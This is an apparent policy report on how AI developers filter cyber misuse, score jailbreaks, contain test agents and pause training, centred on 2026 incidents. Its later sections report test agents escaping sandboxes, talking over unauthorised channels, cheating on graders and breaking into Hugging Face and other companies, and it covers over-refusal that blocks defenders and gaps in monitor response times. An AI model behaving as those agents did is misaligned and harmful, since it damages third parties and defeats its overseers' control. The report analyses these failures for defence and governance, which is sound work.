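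Later review is the best chance of finding an attack spread over many harmless-looking requests. OpenAI looks for signs such as repeated attempts to chain exploits. It can then monitor the account more closely, suggest that the user apply for trusted access, or ban them. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* lists similar reasons why Anthropic keeps data for 30 days, along with finding new jailbreaks and reducing wrongful blocks.

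Classifiers that are separate from the model can keep working after a jailbreak defeats the model's refusals. When a researcher posted an apparent jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the method had only bypassed the model's conversational refusals, and that its strongest protections were in the classifiers. This is a fair reply for the most dangerous requests, but refusals are the main protection for anything the classifiers don't cover.

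With Astra, OpenAI added a monitor for a different danger, an agent that goes beyond its user's instructions. The monitor reads the agent's reasoning and actions and can pause or end the conversation. It runs alongside the agent, so the agent may finish a harmful action before the monitor reacts. Some requests from other software carry no identifier linking them to a single conversation, and for these the monitor can send an alert but cannot pause the work.

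### Which requests to block

In cybersecurity, almost any rule for what a filter should block will also block some legitimate work. Anthropic sorts requests to Fable 5 into four categories. It tries to block all prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, evading antivirus software or taking stolen data out of a network. Defenders do some of these things too, but Anthropic thinks attackers gain far more from them.

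High-risk dual use covers much of a penetration tester's job, including writing exploits and moving from one machine to another. Anthropic blocks this too, until it has better ways to ensure that only people it can trust get access. Low-risk dual use includes scanning public systems and finding flaws that other tools can already find. Anthropic allows many of these requests but blocks a large fraction. Benign use includes fixing known flaws, analysing logs, responding to incidents and taking malware apart to see how it works.

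Anthropic blocks some low-risk requests because its classifiers make mistakes near the boundary between safe and dangerous ones. Allowing only requests that look clearly safe means the classifiers miss fewer dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this band of blocked low-risk requests a "safety margin" and says the company made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Anthropic expected the wrongful blocks to frustrate users, but accepted them so that it could offer the model's other abilities widely. The margin also limits the harm from some jailbreaks, since a method that only unblocks requests within it yields something that was probably harmless anyway.

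### Why a filter is not a limit on ability

OpenAI's results for Astra show how much ability a model can retain behind a filter. Under its default safeguards, Astra completed 2.4 per cent of tasks that required writing a small exploit to prove a flaw was real. With Daybreak Blue, the lighter setting for verified defenders, it completed 92 per cent. The older GPT-5.6 Sol went from 5 per cent to 90 per cent. Someone who judged the two models by their public versions would conclude that Astra was slightly worse at writing exploits.

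A developer that wants to know what its model can do therefore has to loosen or remove the filters. OpenAI published Astra's benchmark results with Blue access, perhaps for this reason. In internal tests, developers often switch the filters off entirely. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI's production safeguards were off as part of its testing procedure when its models broke into Hugging Face in July. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes those safeguards would have prevented the break-in.

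Filters also work only where the developer runs the model or controls the service around it, so they give no protection once someone else has the weights. On a hosted model, the filter has to infer a user's purpose mostly from the text of one request or conversation at a time.

In capability governance, the developer decides before any request arrives whether to train an offensive cyber ability into a model, who may hold a version that has it, and whether to run that model at all. A jailbreak or a thief who steals the weights can bring out the ability to write a certain kind of exploit if the developer has only filtered it, but not if the model lacks it.

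Filters and capability governance overlap in practice. Anthropic sells one model under two filter settings, as Fable and as Mythos, so it uses a filter to enforce its decision about who may have the full ability. Astra's stricter refusal boundary is also a mixed case, because OpenAI trained it into the model but turns it on for particular accounts.

Anthropic's rule about finding vulnerabilities depends on measuring capability. Fable's classifiers should block searches for flaws that other widely available models cannot find, and may allow the rest. Anthropic therefore has to keep testing what its competitors' models can do. As those models improve, Anthropic should be able to let Fable find more.

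### The arithmetic of rare attacks

Even an accurate filter blocks mostly innocent people if attacks are rare. Suppose a model receives one million requests, of which 1,000 are malicious. A filter catches 95 per cent of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the others. It stops 950 attacks and misses 50. It also blocks 1 per cent of 999,000 legitimate requests, or 9,990. The share of blocked requests that are really attacks is

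950 / (950 + 9,990) ≈ 0.087

so more than nine in ten blocks are mistakes. The numbers are invented, but any filter for a rare kind of misuse has this problem. The next table compares that filter with two alternatives.

| Filter | Attacks stopped | Attacks missed | Legitimate requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 95% of attacks, wrongly blocks 1% | 950 | 50 | 9,990 |
| Wider margin: catches 99%, wrongly blocks 5% | 990 | 10 | 49,950 |
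| First filter, then a closer check that confirms 98% of the attacks and releases 90% of the rest | 931 | 69 | 999 |

The wider margin stops 40 more attacks but blocks 39,960 more legitimate requests, or 999 for each extra attack stopped. This could be worthwhile if the attack would shut down a hospital and the legitimate requests are mostly homework. The closer check removes nine-tenths of the wrongful blocks but lets through 19 more attacks. The slower model reads only about 11,000 requests instead of a million, which keeps the computation manageable. OpenAI's pair of classifiers follows the same logic.

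In June, after a reported jailbreak of Fable 5 prompted a US export-control order, Anthropic trained a new classifier. It blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

An average can hide how unevenly wrongful blocks fall on different users. If security professionals sent only 20,000 of the million requests in the example, and all 9,990 wrongful blocks fell on them, they would lose about half of their legitimate requests, while other users would lose none. For the same reason, we can't infer how often Fable 5's filters interrupt a security team from Anthropic's average of under 5 per cent of sessions. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that no system could guarantee to prevent all cyber misuse without severely affecting defensive work.

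### Defenders behind the filter

Hugging Face ran into this problem while responding to the July break-in. Its staff wanted to use AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker, which they knew was an autonomous agent but had not yet traced to OpenAI. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says they first tried leading models from commercial providers. The log was full of real attack commands and exploit code, so the providers' filters blocked the requests.

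The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own machines. They used AI agents to read the log and reconstructed the attack in hours, which they say would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the attacker's data, and the credentials mentioned in it, inside the company.

This was benign use under Anthropic's published categories, so any block would be an error. Hugging Face does not name the providers, so it is unclear whose filters blocked it. The company says the filters could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker, which is plausible because both might submit the same commands and ask what they do. Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model ready to run on their own infrastructure before an incident, but said this was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. The SANS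 Institute, which trains security professionals, likewise recommends testing a cyber-capable open-weight model in advance, because a procedure for requesting exceptions is not a fallback.

*The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026) makes a broader complaint based on the episode. Bianco writes for Talos, the security research group at the network equipment maker Cisco. The penalty is the time defenders lose when a filter designed to protect the general public refuses legitimate security work and an analyst has to do it by hand. Bianco argues that attackers avoid this delay because they can choose an open-weight model that seldom refuses, or strip the safety training out of one. He thinks the penalty was a fair trade while the leading hosted models were far ahead. Now that open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning, defenders increasingly accept the restrictions without getting a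 better model in return.

Bianco wants security teams to track how often their models refuse and to keep an alternative that won't. This is sensible advice, and most teams need it more than Hugging Face did, since its business is hosting open-weight models. His claim about the gap is weaker, because the NCSC estimates that the leading models are still some months ahead in cyber ability, which helps defenders who can legitimately get past the filters. He also gives no figures for how often refusals delay real investigations.

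The developers accept part of the criticism. Before Astra's release, OpenAI said it expected the safeguards to cause more friction than it ultimately intended. It said they might interrupt defensive work and even tasks with no obvious link to security. It planned to reduce the interruptions and widen access through Daybreak. The system card also calls action against whole accounts a "coarse tool" that will catch some valuable defensive work, and offers trusted access as the remedy.

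The jump from 2.4 to 92 per cent suggests that verification works for people who have it. But even the fastest tier of Anthropic's scheme has a two-day target for approval, which is too slow for a company that has just discovered an intruder. Defenders need to apply before an attack. They also need to test the approved model on real attack logs beforehand, because verification loosens the filters without removing them.

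### How well filters withstand jailbreaks

Results from 2026 vary widely. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Anthropic reported in January that a defence had withstood more than 1,700 hours of testing and 198,000 attempts without a universal jailbreak. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works on many different forbidden requests. Testers did find narrower jailbreaks.

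In April, AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied for the test, including long tasks in which the model acted as an agent. AISI also jailbroke Fable 5 within hours for single exchanges and within days for agent tasks. At the end of June, Anthropic stated that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. These findings can't be used to rank the companies, because the testers, defences and attack methods differed.

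Whether a jailbreak is universal matters because an attack usually takes several steps. Suppose a filter misses 5 per cent of forbidden requests, and an attacker needs three different forbidden answers. If the misses are independent, the chance of getting all three on the first try is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 8,000. With a universal jailbreak, the misses are no longer independent, because the method that gets the first answer will probably get the others. Repeated attempts also help the attacker, unless the developer closes the account first.

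OpenAI's Astra refused 91.5 per cent of a fixed set of cyber jailbreak prompts, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This comparison somewhat favours Astra, because attacking programs had written the prompts to defeat OpenAI's earlier models. Half of the prompts came from a program that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, so memorisation probably doesn't explain all of the gain. The test covered only the model's own refusals, without the classifiers.

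OpenAI also tested the whole system. It reran known cyber jailbreaks, and none led to a successful exploit on ExploitBench. Its own search for new jailbreaks found some that got Astra to help develop exploits, and OpenAI added countermeasures. Four outside companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. Some jailbreaks make a model's answers worse, so a serious one had to unlock forbidden behaviour and leave the model able to do the work well.

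Outsiders may need longer to get past the filters than OpenAI's own testers, who could read the model's private reasoning and the filters' policies. But attackers have more time than any pre-release test allows, and Anthropic says it is probably impossible to make a model fully resistant to attack.

### Scoring how serious a jailbreak is

If some jailbreaks are inevitable, developers and governments need a way to tell the trivial ones from the dangerous ones. Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale soon after Fable 5 returned to service, and is developing it with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale runs from 0 (informational) through low, medium and high to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

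Four factors determine the score:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. It scores highest if the output is at expert level or greatly speeds up an expert.
- Breadth is the number of different targets and kinds of attack for which the method works. A method that works on only one vulnerability scores zero here.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the method into a working attack.
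- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could learn the method. A public one gets full marks, and one that a trusted researcher has kept confidential gets none.

The assessor adds the four scores to get a provisional level, then may raise it but not lower it. The assessor might raise it, for example, because the jailbreak produced a severe new vulnerability in widely used software, or because no fix is likely soon.

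If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets a 0 overall, however easy or well known it is. For the gain to count as zero, Riegler and colleagues require that a publicly available tool produce an equivalent result in a reasonable time, with an equivalent harness and no extra expert help. The reasoning is that an attacker who can get the same thing elsewhere gains nothing from the jailbreak, so closing it would not make anyone safer.

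Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell just before then would have been serious, because no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score 0 today, even though the model's behaviour is the same, because every scanner now detects the flaw.

The jailbreak behind the June order would presumably score 0 or close to it. Anthropic found that weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could also reproduce the one exploit in the report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result and wrote the scale after the dispute. Comparing jailbreaks with public tools is still a good principle, and others can repeat the tests.

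One weakness in the draft, which Anthropic's partners could fix, is that adding up the factors may give too much weight to publicity. If each factor runs from 0 to 4, a well-known, easy jailbreak that works on everything but scores only 1 for added ability totals 13, while a secret, difficult one that gives an expert a major new ability against a single target totals 4. Assessors can raise the second score at their discretion, but it would then depend on their judgment rather than on the sum of the factors.

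CNAS proposed its own four factors a few days before Anthropic published the draft in full. One of them, depth, measures whether a jailbreak works for one exchange, a longer conversation, or a long task carried out by an agent. Anthropic's scale has no direct counterpart. Depth seems worth adding to that scale for cyberattacks, which often take an agent many hours.

A jailbreak's severity can also change after it is scored. It falls as public tools catch up, as with Log4Shell. It can rise when a developer releases a stronger model, because a method that unlocked nothing new in the old model may unlock expert-level exploits in the new one. Developers would have to rescore old jailbreaks with each release.

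## Sandboxing, and why capability tests depend on it

Deployment filters limit what people can get out of a released model, but testers have to switch them off to measure its full ability. The sandbox then becomes the main barrier between the model and other people's computers. In 2026 that barrier failed, or turned out to be missing, in tests of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google.

### What a sandbox restricts

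*Application Sandboxing* (Krzyzanowski, 2020) explains that sandboxes let people run code from untrustworthy sources and let security researchers watch what a suspicious program tries to do. An AI agent's sandbox works on the same principle. The model runs on the developer's servers and writes commands, and the harness sends them to a separate, isolated computer that executes them and returns the results. The sandbox limits what the commands can reach, but it doesn't affect which commands the model writes.

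Testers usually restrict an agent's privileges so that it can't change system settings or read other users' data. They give it its own files, often a temporary copy that disappears after the test. They block its network connections or allow only a short list of destinations. They also isolate agents working on separate tasks from each other, because agents that can exchange messages can combine their discoveries.

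These restrictions come in layers. A container gives each run its own files and programs but shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with other containers on the same machine. A flaw in the kernel can let an agent out. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer with its own kernel, so an agent has to find a flaw in the imitation to reach the real machine. The network perimeter surrounds both, and its firewalls control which connections may leave. According to Schneier's *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026), an off-the-shelf virtual machine is not enough to contain a modern cyber-capable agent, because it includes too much software that could have flaws.

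The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, distinguishes containment from authorisation. A sandbox determines whether an agent can reach a resource, and authorisation determines what the agent may do with it. In the Coalition's example, an agent had permission to use a gym's booking system, but no limit on whose reservation it could act on. A stronger sandbox would not have helped, since the agent needed the booking system to do its job.

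A sandbox that blocked everything would also be useless for many tests, because agents often need to install software or look something up. Before July 2026, OpenAI allowed no internet access for some tasks and limited browsing or software installation for others. Each exception makes the test more realistic but adds another piece of software that the agent might be able to exploit.

### Testing without filters

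When testers remove the filters, they also remove a protection that would normally stop the model from attacking anyone. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) calls this "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained".

Testers remove filters because they can hide an agent's skill, but they can leave on a monitor that reads the agent's actions and alerts staff, since it does not have this effect. It is harder to decide whether to keep instructions to stay within the test environment, because they might make a model more cautious in general and lower its score.

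Capability tests and containment depend on each other. A developer needs to know how capable a model is to choose a strong enough sandbox, but needs the sandbox to find out. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do. As a formula,

expected harm = *p* × *d*

where *p* is the probability that an agent escapes during a run and *d* is the damage it could then cause. If a new model could do ten times as much damage as the last one, its sandbox has to fail a tenth as often to keep the expected harm the same. But a model that is better at finding flaws is also more likely to escape from the same sandbox. If *p* triples while *d* grows tenfold, the expected harm is 30 times as large. When a test reveals such a jump in ability, the run that revealed it has already taken place in the old sandbox.

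A developer can reduce this problem by assuming a new model is stronger than the evidence so far proves, as OpenAI did with Astra. It can also start with short runs and small computing budgets, and read the logs before allowing more. OpenAI's results from July suggest this would help, because agents were more likely to probe their sandbox the longer they could work. However, small budgets understate a model's ability, so the developer eventually has to run the more dangerous test with a larger budget.

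### Why barriers have to fail independently

Suppose an agent has to get through two barriers, such as a virtual machine and a firewall, and each fails once in 100 runs. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same run is

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

or one in 10,000. Now suppose both barriers rely on the same component, such as a service that stores the administrator passwords for each. If that component fails, both barriers fail together. Let *c* be the probability that the shared component fails, and let each barrier still fail once in 100 runs overall. The chance that a barrier fails for reasons of its own is then *a* = 1 − 0.99 / (1 − *c*), and the chance that both fail is

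*c* + (1 − *c*) × *a*²

| How often the shared component fails | How often both barriers fail |
|---|---|
| Never | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 runs | 1 in 925 |
| 1 in 200 runs | 1 in 199 |
| 1 in 100 runs (the barriers have no other weakness) | 1 in 100 |

When the shared component causes about half of each barrier's failures, an agent gets through both about 50 times as often as it would if the barriers failed independently. A third barrier that relied on the same component would leave the rate at about 1 in 200, so the developer would do better to remove the shared component.

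Even one escape in 10,000 runs is too many for a large developer. Anthropic examined 141,006 test runs in its July review, and at that rate about 14 would have escaped. This estimate is optimistic because it treats failures as accidents. An agent may search for a weakness on purpose, and once it finds one, other agents can use it if they can communicate.

OpenAI came to a similar view in its technical report on the July incident. It wants several independent controls for each security objective, covering prevention, detection and response, and says no single control should be assumed fully robust. During the incident, its agents read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. An intruder with such credentials might be able to interfere with the tool meant to detect it.

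### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using ExploitGym to test whether several models could exploit software flaws. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public. Another, a research model of comparable size that OpenAI never intended to release, carried out most of the attack.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the tests lacked other protections used in its products, besides the classifiers that OpenAI had deliberately switched off. The models did not have the products' system prompt (standing instructions that, among other things, encourage a model to stay within bounds) or the automatic reviewer that checks risky actions. OpenAI ran monitors that read models' written reasoning during many training runs and for most of its internal coding agents, but it did not use them on these tests.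 It could have monitored the tests and still measured the models' full ability.

OpenAI had tested the sandbox and believed it was sound, but the models got past their isolation and reached the internet. They then looked for solutions to the test, inferring that Hugging Face might host them. The table gives the main dates, mostly from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
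| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an unauthorised channel to communicate with other agents, and sees cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Staff trace the activity to an ExploitGym run and advise that the run does not have to stop |
| 5 July | After agents cause an outage, OpenAI opens a security incident and begins repairs |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests |
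| 8 July | Agents regain access to the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who is behind it |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its models to the intrusion and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |

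The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and gained full control of at least one. They obtained production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used accounts belonging to customers of other online services. Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with the public models and datasets it hosts, and confirmed that its published software was clean. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or the availability of its products, although the agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters.

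Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI did, using a system in which language models sort through security alerts. OpenAI's alert of 19 July came eight days after the break-in began and concerned suspicious activity on OpenAI's own network. Hugging Face might eventually have identified the source itself, because the name of an OpenAI server had appeared in its investigation.

There had been other warnings. *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) notes that the research model had also escaped from OpenAI's sandboxes in other tests, though it did not break into another company in those cases. Anthropic had reported that a Mythos model escaped from a sandbox during safety testing and emailed a researcher about its task.

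### Unsolvable tasks and the effect of the production set-up

OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks before the incident. Some of these may be impossible. They made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another over the unauthorised channel during the incident. In proportion to their number, the unsolved tasks came up about 47 times as often as the others:

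(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

An agent that works for a long time on a task no earlier model has solved is especially likely to try something outside the test. To help prevent incidents, a tester could watch those runs more closely, limit their length, or give the agent an accepted way to report that it is stuck. But a developer can't simply delete the unsolved tasks, because the first model to solve one legitimately would show the new ability that the test is meant to detect.

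Many of the agents had already obtained the answers they needed by cheating. They kept attacking Hugging Face because they expected the grading program to check whether they had used the intended method. OpenAI's version of the program did not check this, so the extra attacks could not improve their scores.

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. With no change to the sandbox, the rate could drop more than 100-fold when the model had the harness and system prompt that OpenAI uses in its products. But OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and does not give the underlying rates. If one run in ten attacked infrastructure without the production set-up, a 100-fold reduction would still leave ten attacks in 10,000 runs. Testers would also need to know whether the set-up lowers the model's score on the exploit tasks.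 If it doesn't, they have little reason to leave it out.

OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That is probably right, but OpenAI had used hindsight to improve its monitors' ability to recognise this kind of behaviour. The result is weaker evidence of how quickly they would catch an agent that does something new.

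### The new rules

By 23 July, OpenAI had responded by shutting down all work involving the family of research models and locking away their weights. Two days later, it stopped all training and use of the model behind the attack. It then changed the conditions for resuming such work, and paused some training in August while it did so.

OpenAI now requires high-risk or untrusted code written by a model to run inside a virtual machine. The sandbox and the wider computer cluster have separate network controls, so an agent that gets past the sandbox's controls still faces the cluster's. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that agents can reach, because agents could use them to bypass both layers. Technical controls stop workloads from changing their own network boundaries. OpenAI is developing tools that use its own models to test the barriers regularly,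 because later changes to the system can open gaps in a sandbox that was secure when it was built.

In August, OpenAI barred high-risk workloads from direct or indirect internet access. These workloads could use only stored copies of web pages, and only when a task required them. Other research could fetch live pages if OpenAI approved the case. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its frontier training was running without any live internet access by November.

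OpenAI requires monitoring whenever Astra uses tools, and the same requirement covers all testing and reinforcement learning in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. OpenAI describes a staged system in which activation classifiers run at every token and pass anything suspicious to larger, more compute-intensive systems, which examine the agent's actions and reasoning. This staging helps keep average overhead to about 20 per cent, though the figure varies a lot between workloads.

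OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detects concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, on-call staff then have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. An agent could therefore keep running for about an hour. On 11 July, the agents shared Hugging Face's credentials with one another 26 minutes after they first extracted confidential data from the company. An hour is fast enough if the monitor detects early probing of the sandbox, as OpenAI believes it would have in July, but too slow if the first sign is an attack on another company. OpenAI is working towards fully automatic shutdown for severe cases.

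The company is also changing its training so that agents get credit for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. It separately trains them to distrust instructions from agents with no authority over them.

### Similar incidents at other developers

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its records. Among the 141,006 runs, it found six in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The earliest cases dated from April. Irregular provided the test environment in every case, and a misunderstanding between the two companies had left it connected to the internet. Anthropic had told the models in its prompt that they were in a simulation without internet access.

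In the most serious case, a fictional company in the test shared its name with a real website, and Claude Opus 4.7 got into a database holding several hundred rows of the real company's data. In another, Mythos 5 published malicious code that ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company. In the third, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

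The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and carried on. Mythos 5 considered the possibility but convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. The research model, the newest of the three, eventually concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic about this pattern but warns against reading much into it, because the three situations differed and were not a controlled experiment.

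Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July, the day it began the review and found the first suspicious records. The two organisations it had reached by the time of its report had not noticed the intrusions. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so a developer that checks only a small sample of its logs would probably miss such cases.

Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that Meta disclosed a similar incident on 5 August and that a configuration error was responsible. Willison (2026), a software developer who collects such cases on his blog, quotes Meta's spokesperson as saying that Irregular had misconfigured the test and that the model, Muse Spark, had exploited a vulnerability in another company's systems. Anthropic gave outsiders far more to check than Meta did by publishing the number of runs it had reviewed, the models involved and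 its own mistakes.

Willison's list includes two more developers whose models broke into real systems in tests run by Irregular. OpenAI reported that one of its models had attacked a real website because, as in Anthropic's worst case, the fictional target shared its name. Google confirmed in September that Gemini had got into the systems of three companies in May. Google had known since July but did not think the cases warranted public disclosure, because the model had done no harm and had stopped each time it identified the company as real.

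Tests of models from four competing developers therefore failed at the same supplier. Independent testers are useful because a developer may overlook its own mistakes, but a mistake by a shared tester can affect every developer that uses it. Each developer could have caught the problem by checking for itself whether the test environment could reach the internet.

AISI's failure was different because it had deliberately given agents internet access for two cyber challenges, with the developers' classifiers switched off. According to its report, which Willison quotes, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 19 instances across 122 attempts. Some of these actions targeted real people, including with deceptive emails. The attacks failed, and AISI knew of no resulting harm.

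### Containment, alignment or governance

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, treat the OpenAI incident as a failure of containment. They object to the many news reports that said the models had "gone rogue", because this shifts responsibility away from the people who disabled the safeguards and did not isolate the test properly. In their view, the models followed instructions to find complex paths through a computer system, and nobody had reliably enforced any limits. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* likewise finds that only the attacker's speed and autonomy were new, and that the lessons are mostly old ones, such as isolating whatever executes code and giving accounts as few privileges as possible.

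The cases at Anthropic and Meta support this reading, since those models reached the internet through connections that people had left open. Anthropic describes its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend). The reading fits OpenAI's case less well. OpenAI had not asked its models to attack another company, and some agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised but continued anyway, while others refused to take part. Since agents in the same badly contained test behaved so differently, the models' dispositions must matter as well as the sandbox.

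OpenAI puts more weight on alignment. Its investigation found that during training, models had increasingly cheated, probed their environment and communicated through improvised channels, and that training had sometimes rewarded them for it. One agent, assigned to recreate a piece of software, broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received full credit. This explains why the models tried to escape. Better alignment makes escape attempts less frequent, but developers still need a sandbox that can stop them, because they run capability tests before they know how a model will behave.

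Matthew Green, whom Willison quotes, points out that agents in separate sandboxes were able to leave instructions for one another, and that those instructions changed what the recipients did. Isolating each agent from the internet is therefore not enough if agents share anything they can write to. Green adds that personal agents connected by email and shared documents would have the same opportunity.

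The governance interpretation is that OpenAI let its models' abilities outgrow its safeguards despite evidence that this was happening. The break-in at Hugging Face came about six weeks after the first internal observation and two weeks after the 27 June alert. The people who led the response on 5 July did not know the significance of the agents' communication, and tests resumed two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI admitted some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The company has since begun to set out which behaviour staff must escalate, who can stop a run and who may approve a restart.

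OpenAI's thresholds contributed to the problem. Its Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development only for models at the Critical level, and OpenAI had not yet placed any model there. Yet safety experts took the attack as a sign of Critical ability, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. That requirement therefore depended on a finding that OpenAI made only after a model had done the damage.

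This reading explains more of the OpenAI incident than the other two. Engineers will always miss some flaws in a sandbox, and no developer can yet guarantee a model's behaviour, but people had seen both problems weeks earlier and could have stopped the tests. This judgement relies heavily on OpenAI's own account. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, investigated the models' behaviour independently, but their work did not cover checking the claims in OpenAI's report, and they believed OpenAI's redactions had removed important information from their own report. OpenAI's search for other cases was also incomplete. In October the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, announced that it had searched its own sites for OpenAI's agents and found unauthorised edits and failed attempts to exploit one of its tools.

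Woodward and Rogoyski also think regulators concentrate on the terms on which developers release models to the public and pay too little attention to how models are deployed and contained. A rule that applies only at release would not have covered the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, because OpenAI never planned to release it.

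## Decisions to pause training or withhold a model

A model can do damage before anyone outside the company can use it, so a developer may have to stop training or testing as well as restrict release. This is the most expensive form of capability governance because it delays the developer's products while rivals keep working.

Developers began promising to pause training or withhold models before they had models that would test those promises. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) explains the basic form. If a model has a certain ability, the developer must have certain protections in place, and it will delay release or development if they are not ready. People who disagree about how soon a dangerous ability will arrive can still agree on what to do if it does.

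### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards before release for models that reach High capability, and during development as well for models that reach Critical. The development requirement applies even if OpenAI never plans to release the model. The framework also requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of Critical models until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had specified none when it wrote this in April 2025, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical.

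OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms. The group reads the Capabilities Report and the Safeguards Report, which describes how a model could still cause severe harm and how well each safeguard works. It can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or recommend stronger safeguards or narrower terms of release.

The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and may do so without the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. The committee now belongs to the board of the nonprofit that controls the company. The people with the most technical knowledge of a model therefore cannot block its release, but the board's part-time directors can.

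### Astra, from suspicion to release

On 7 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra and paused internal uses of the model that did not meet its new security standard. Work that met the standard continued, and OpenAI moved safety and alignment research to the new environments first. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, a White House official said the company had volunteered its plan to delay the release.

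On 18 August OpenAI disclosed a broader slowdown. It had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called this the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety. The article also noted that the Preparedness Framework had committed OpenAI to pausing once a model reached Critical.

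The framework probably did not cause the two-week pause. OpenAI later wrote that the pause followed the Hugging Face incident and was meant to harden its training systems. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) dates the company's first halt to July, before the finding about Astra. In an interview quoted by thezvi, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also attributed the pause to "various degrees of misalignment" in unreleased models. The finding of 7 August did stop work that missed the security standard, but OpenAI would probably have paused some training that summer even without a cyber threshold.

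OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, once its new safety and security requirements were in place, but kept some smaller experimental runs on hold. It formally designated Astra as Critical on 1 September and released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement.

Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that ordinary users could use Astra to review code for security problems but not to create exploits. A small group of testers got the advanced abilities first, and OpenAI planned to extend them to verified defenders through Daybreak Blue.

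OpenAI had to show that Astra would be safe against both malicious users and its own unauthorised actions. To test for unauthorised actions, it added bait to the hardest ExploitGym tasks: surrounding infrastructure that a model could attack instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, attacked this infrastructure in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra never did. In a separate simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

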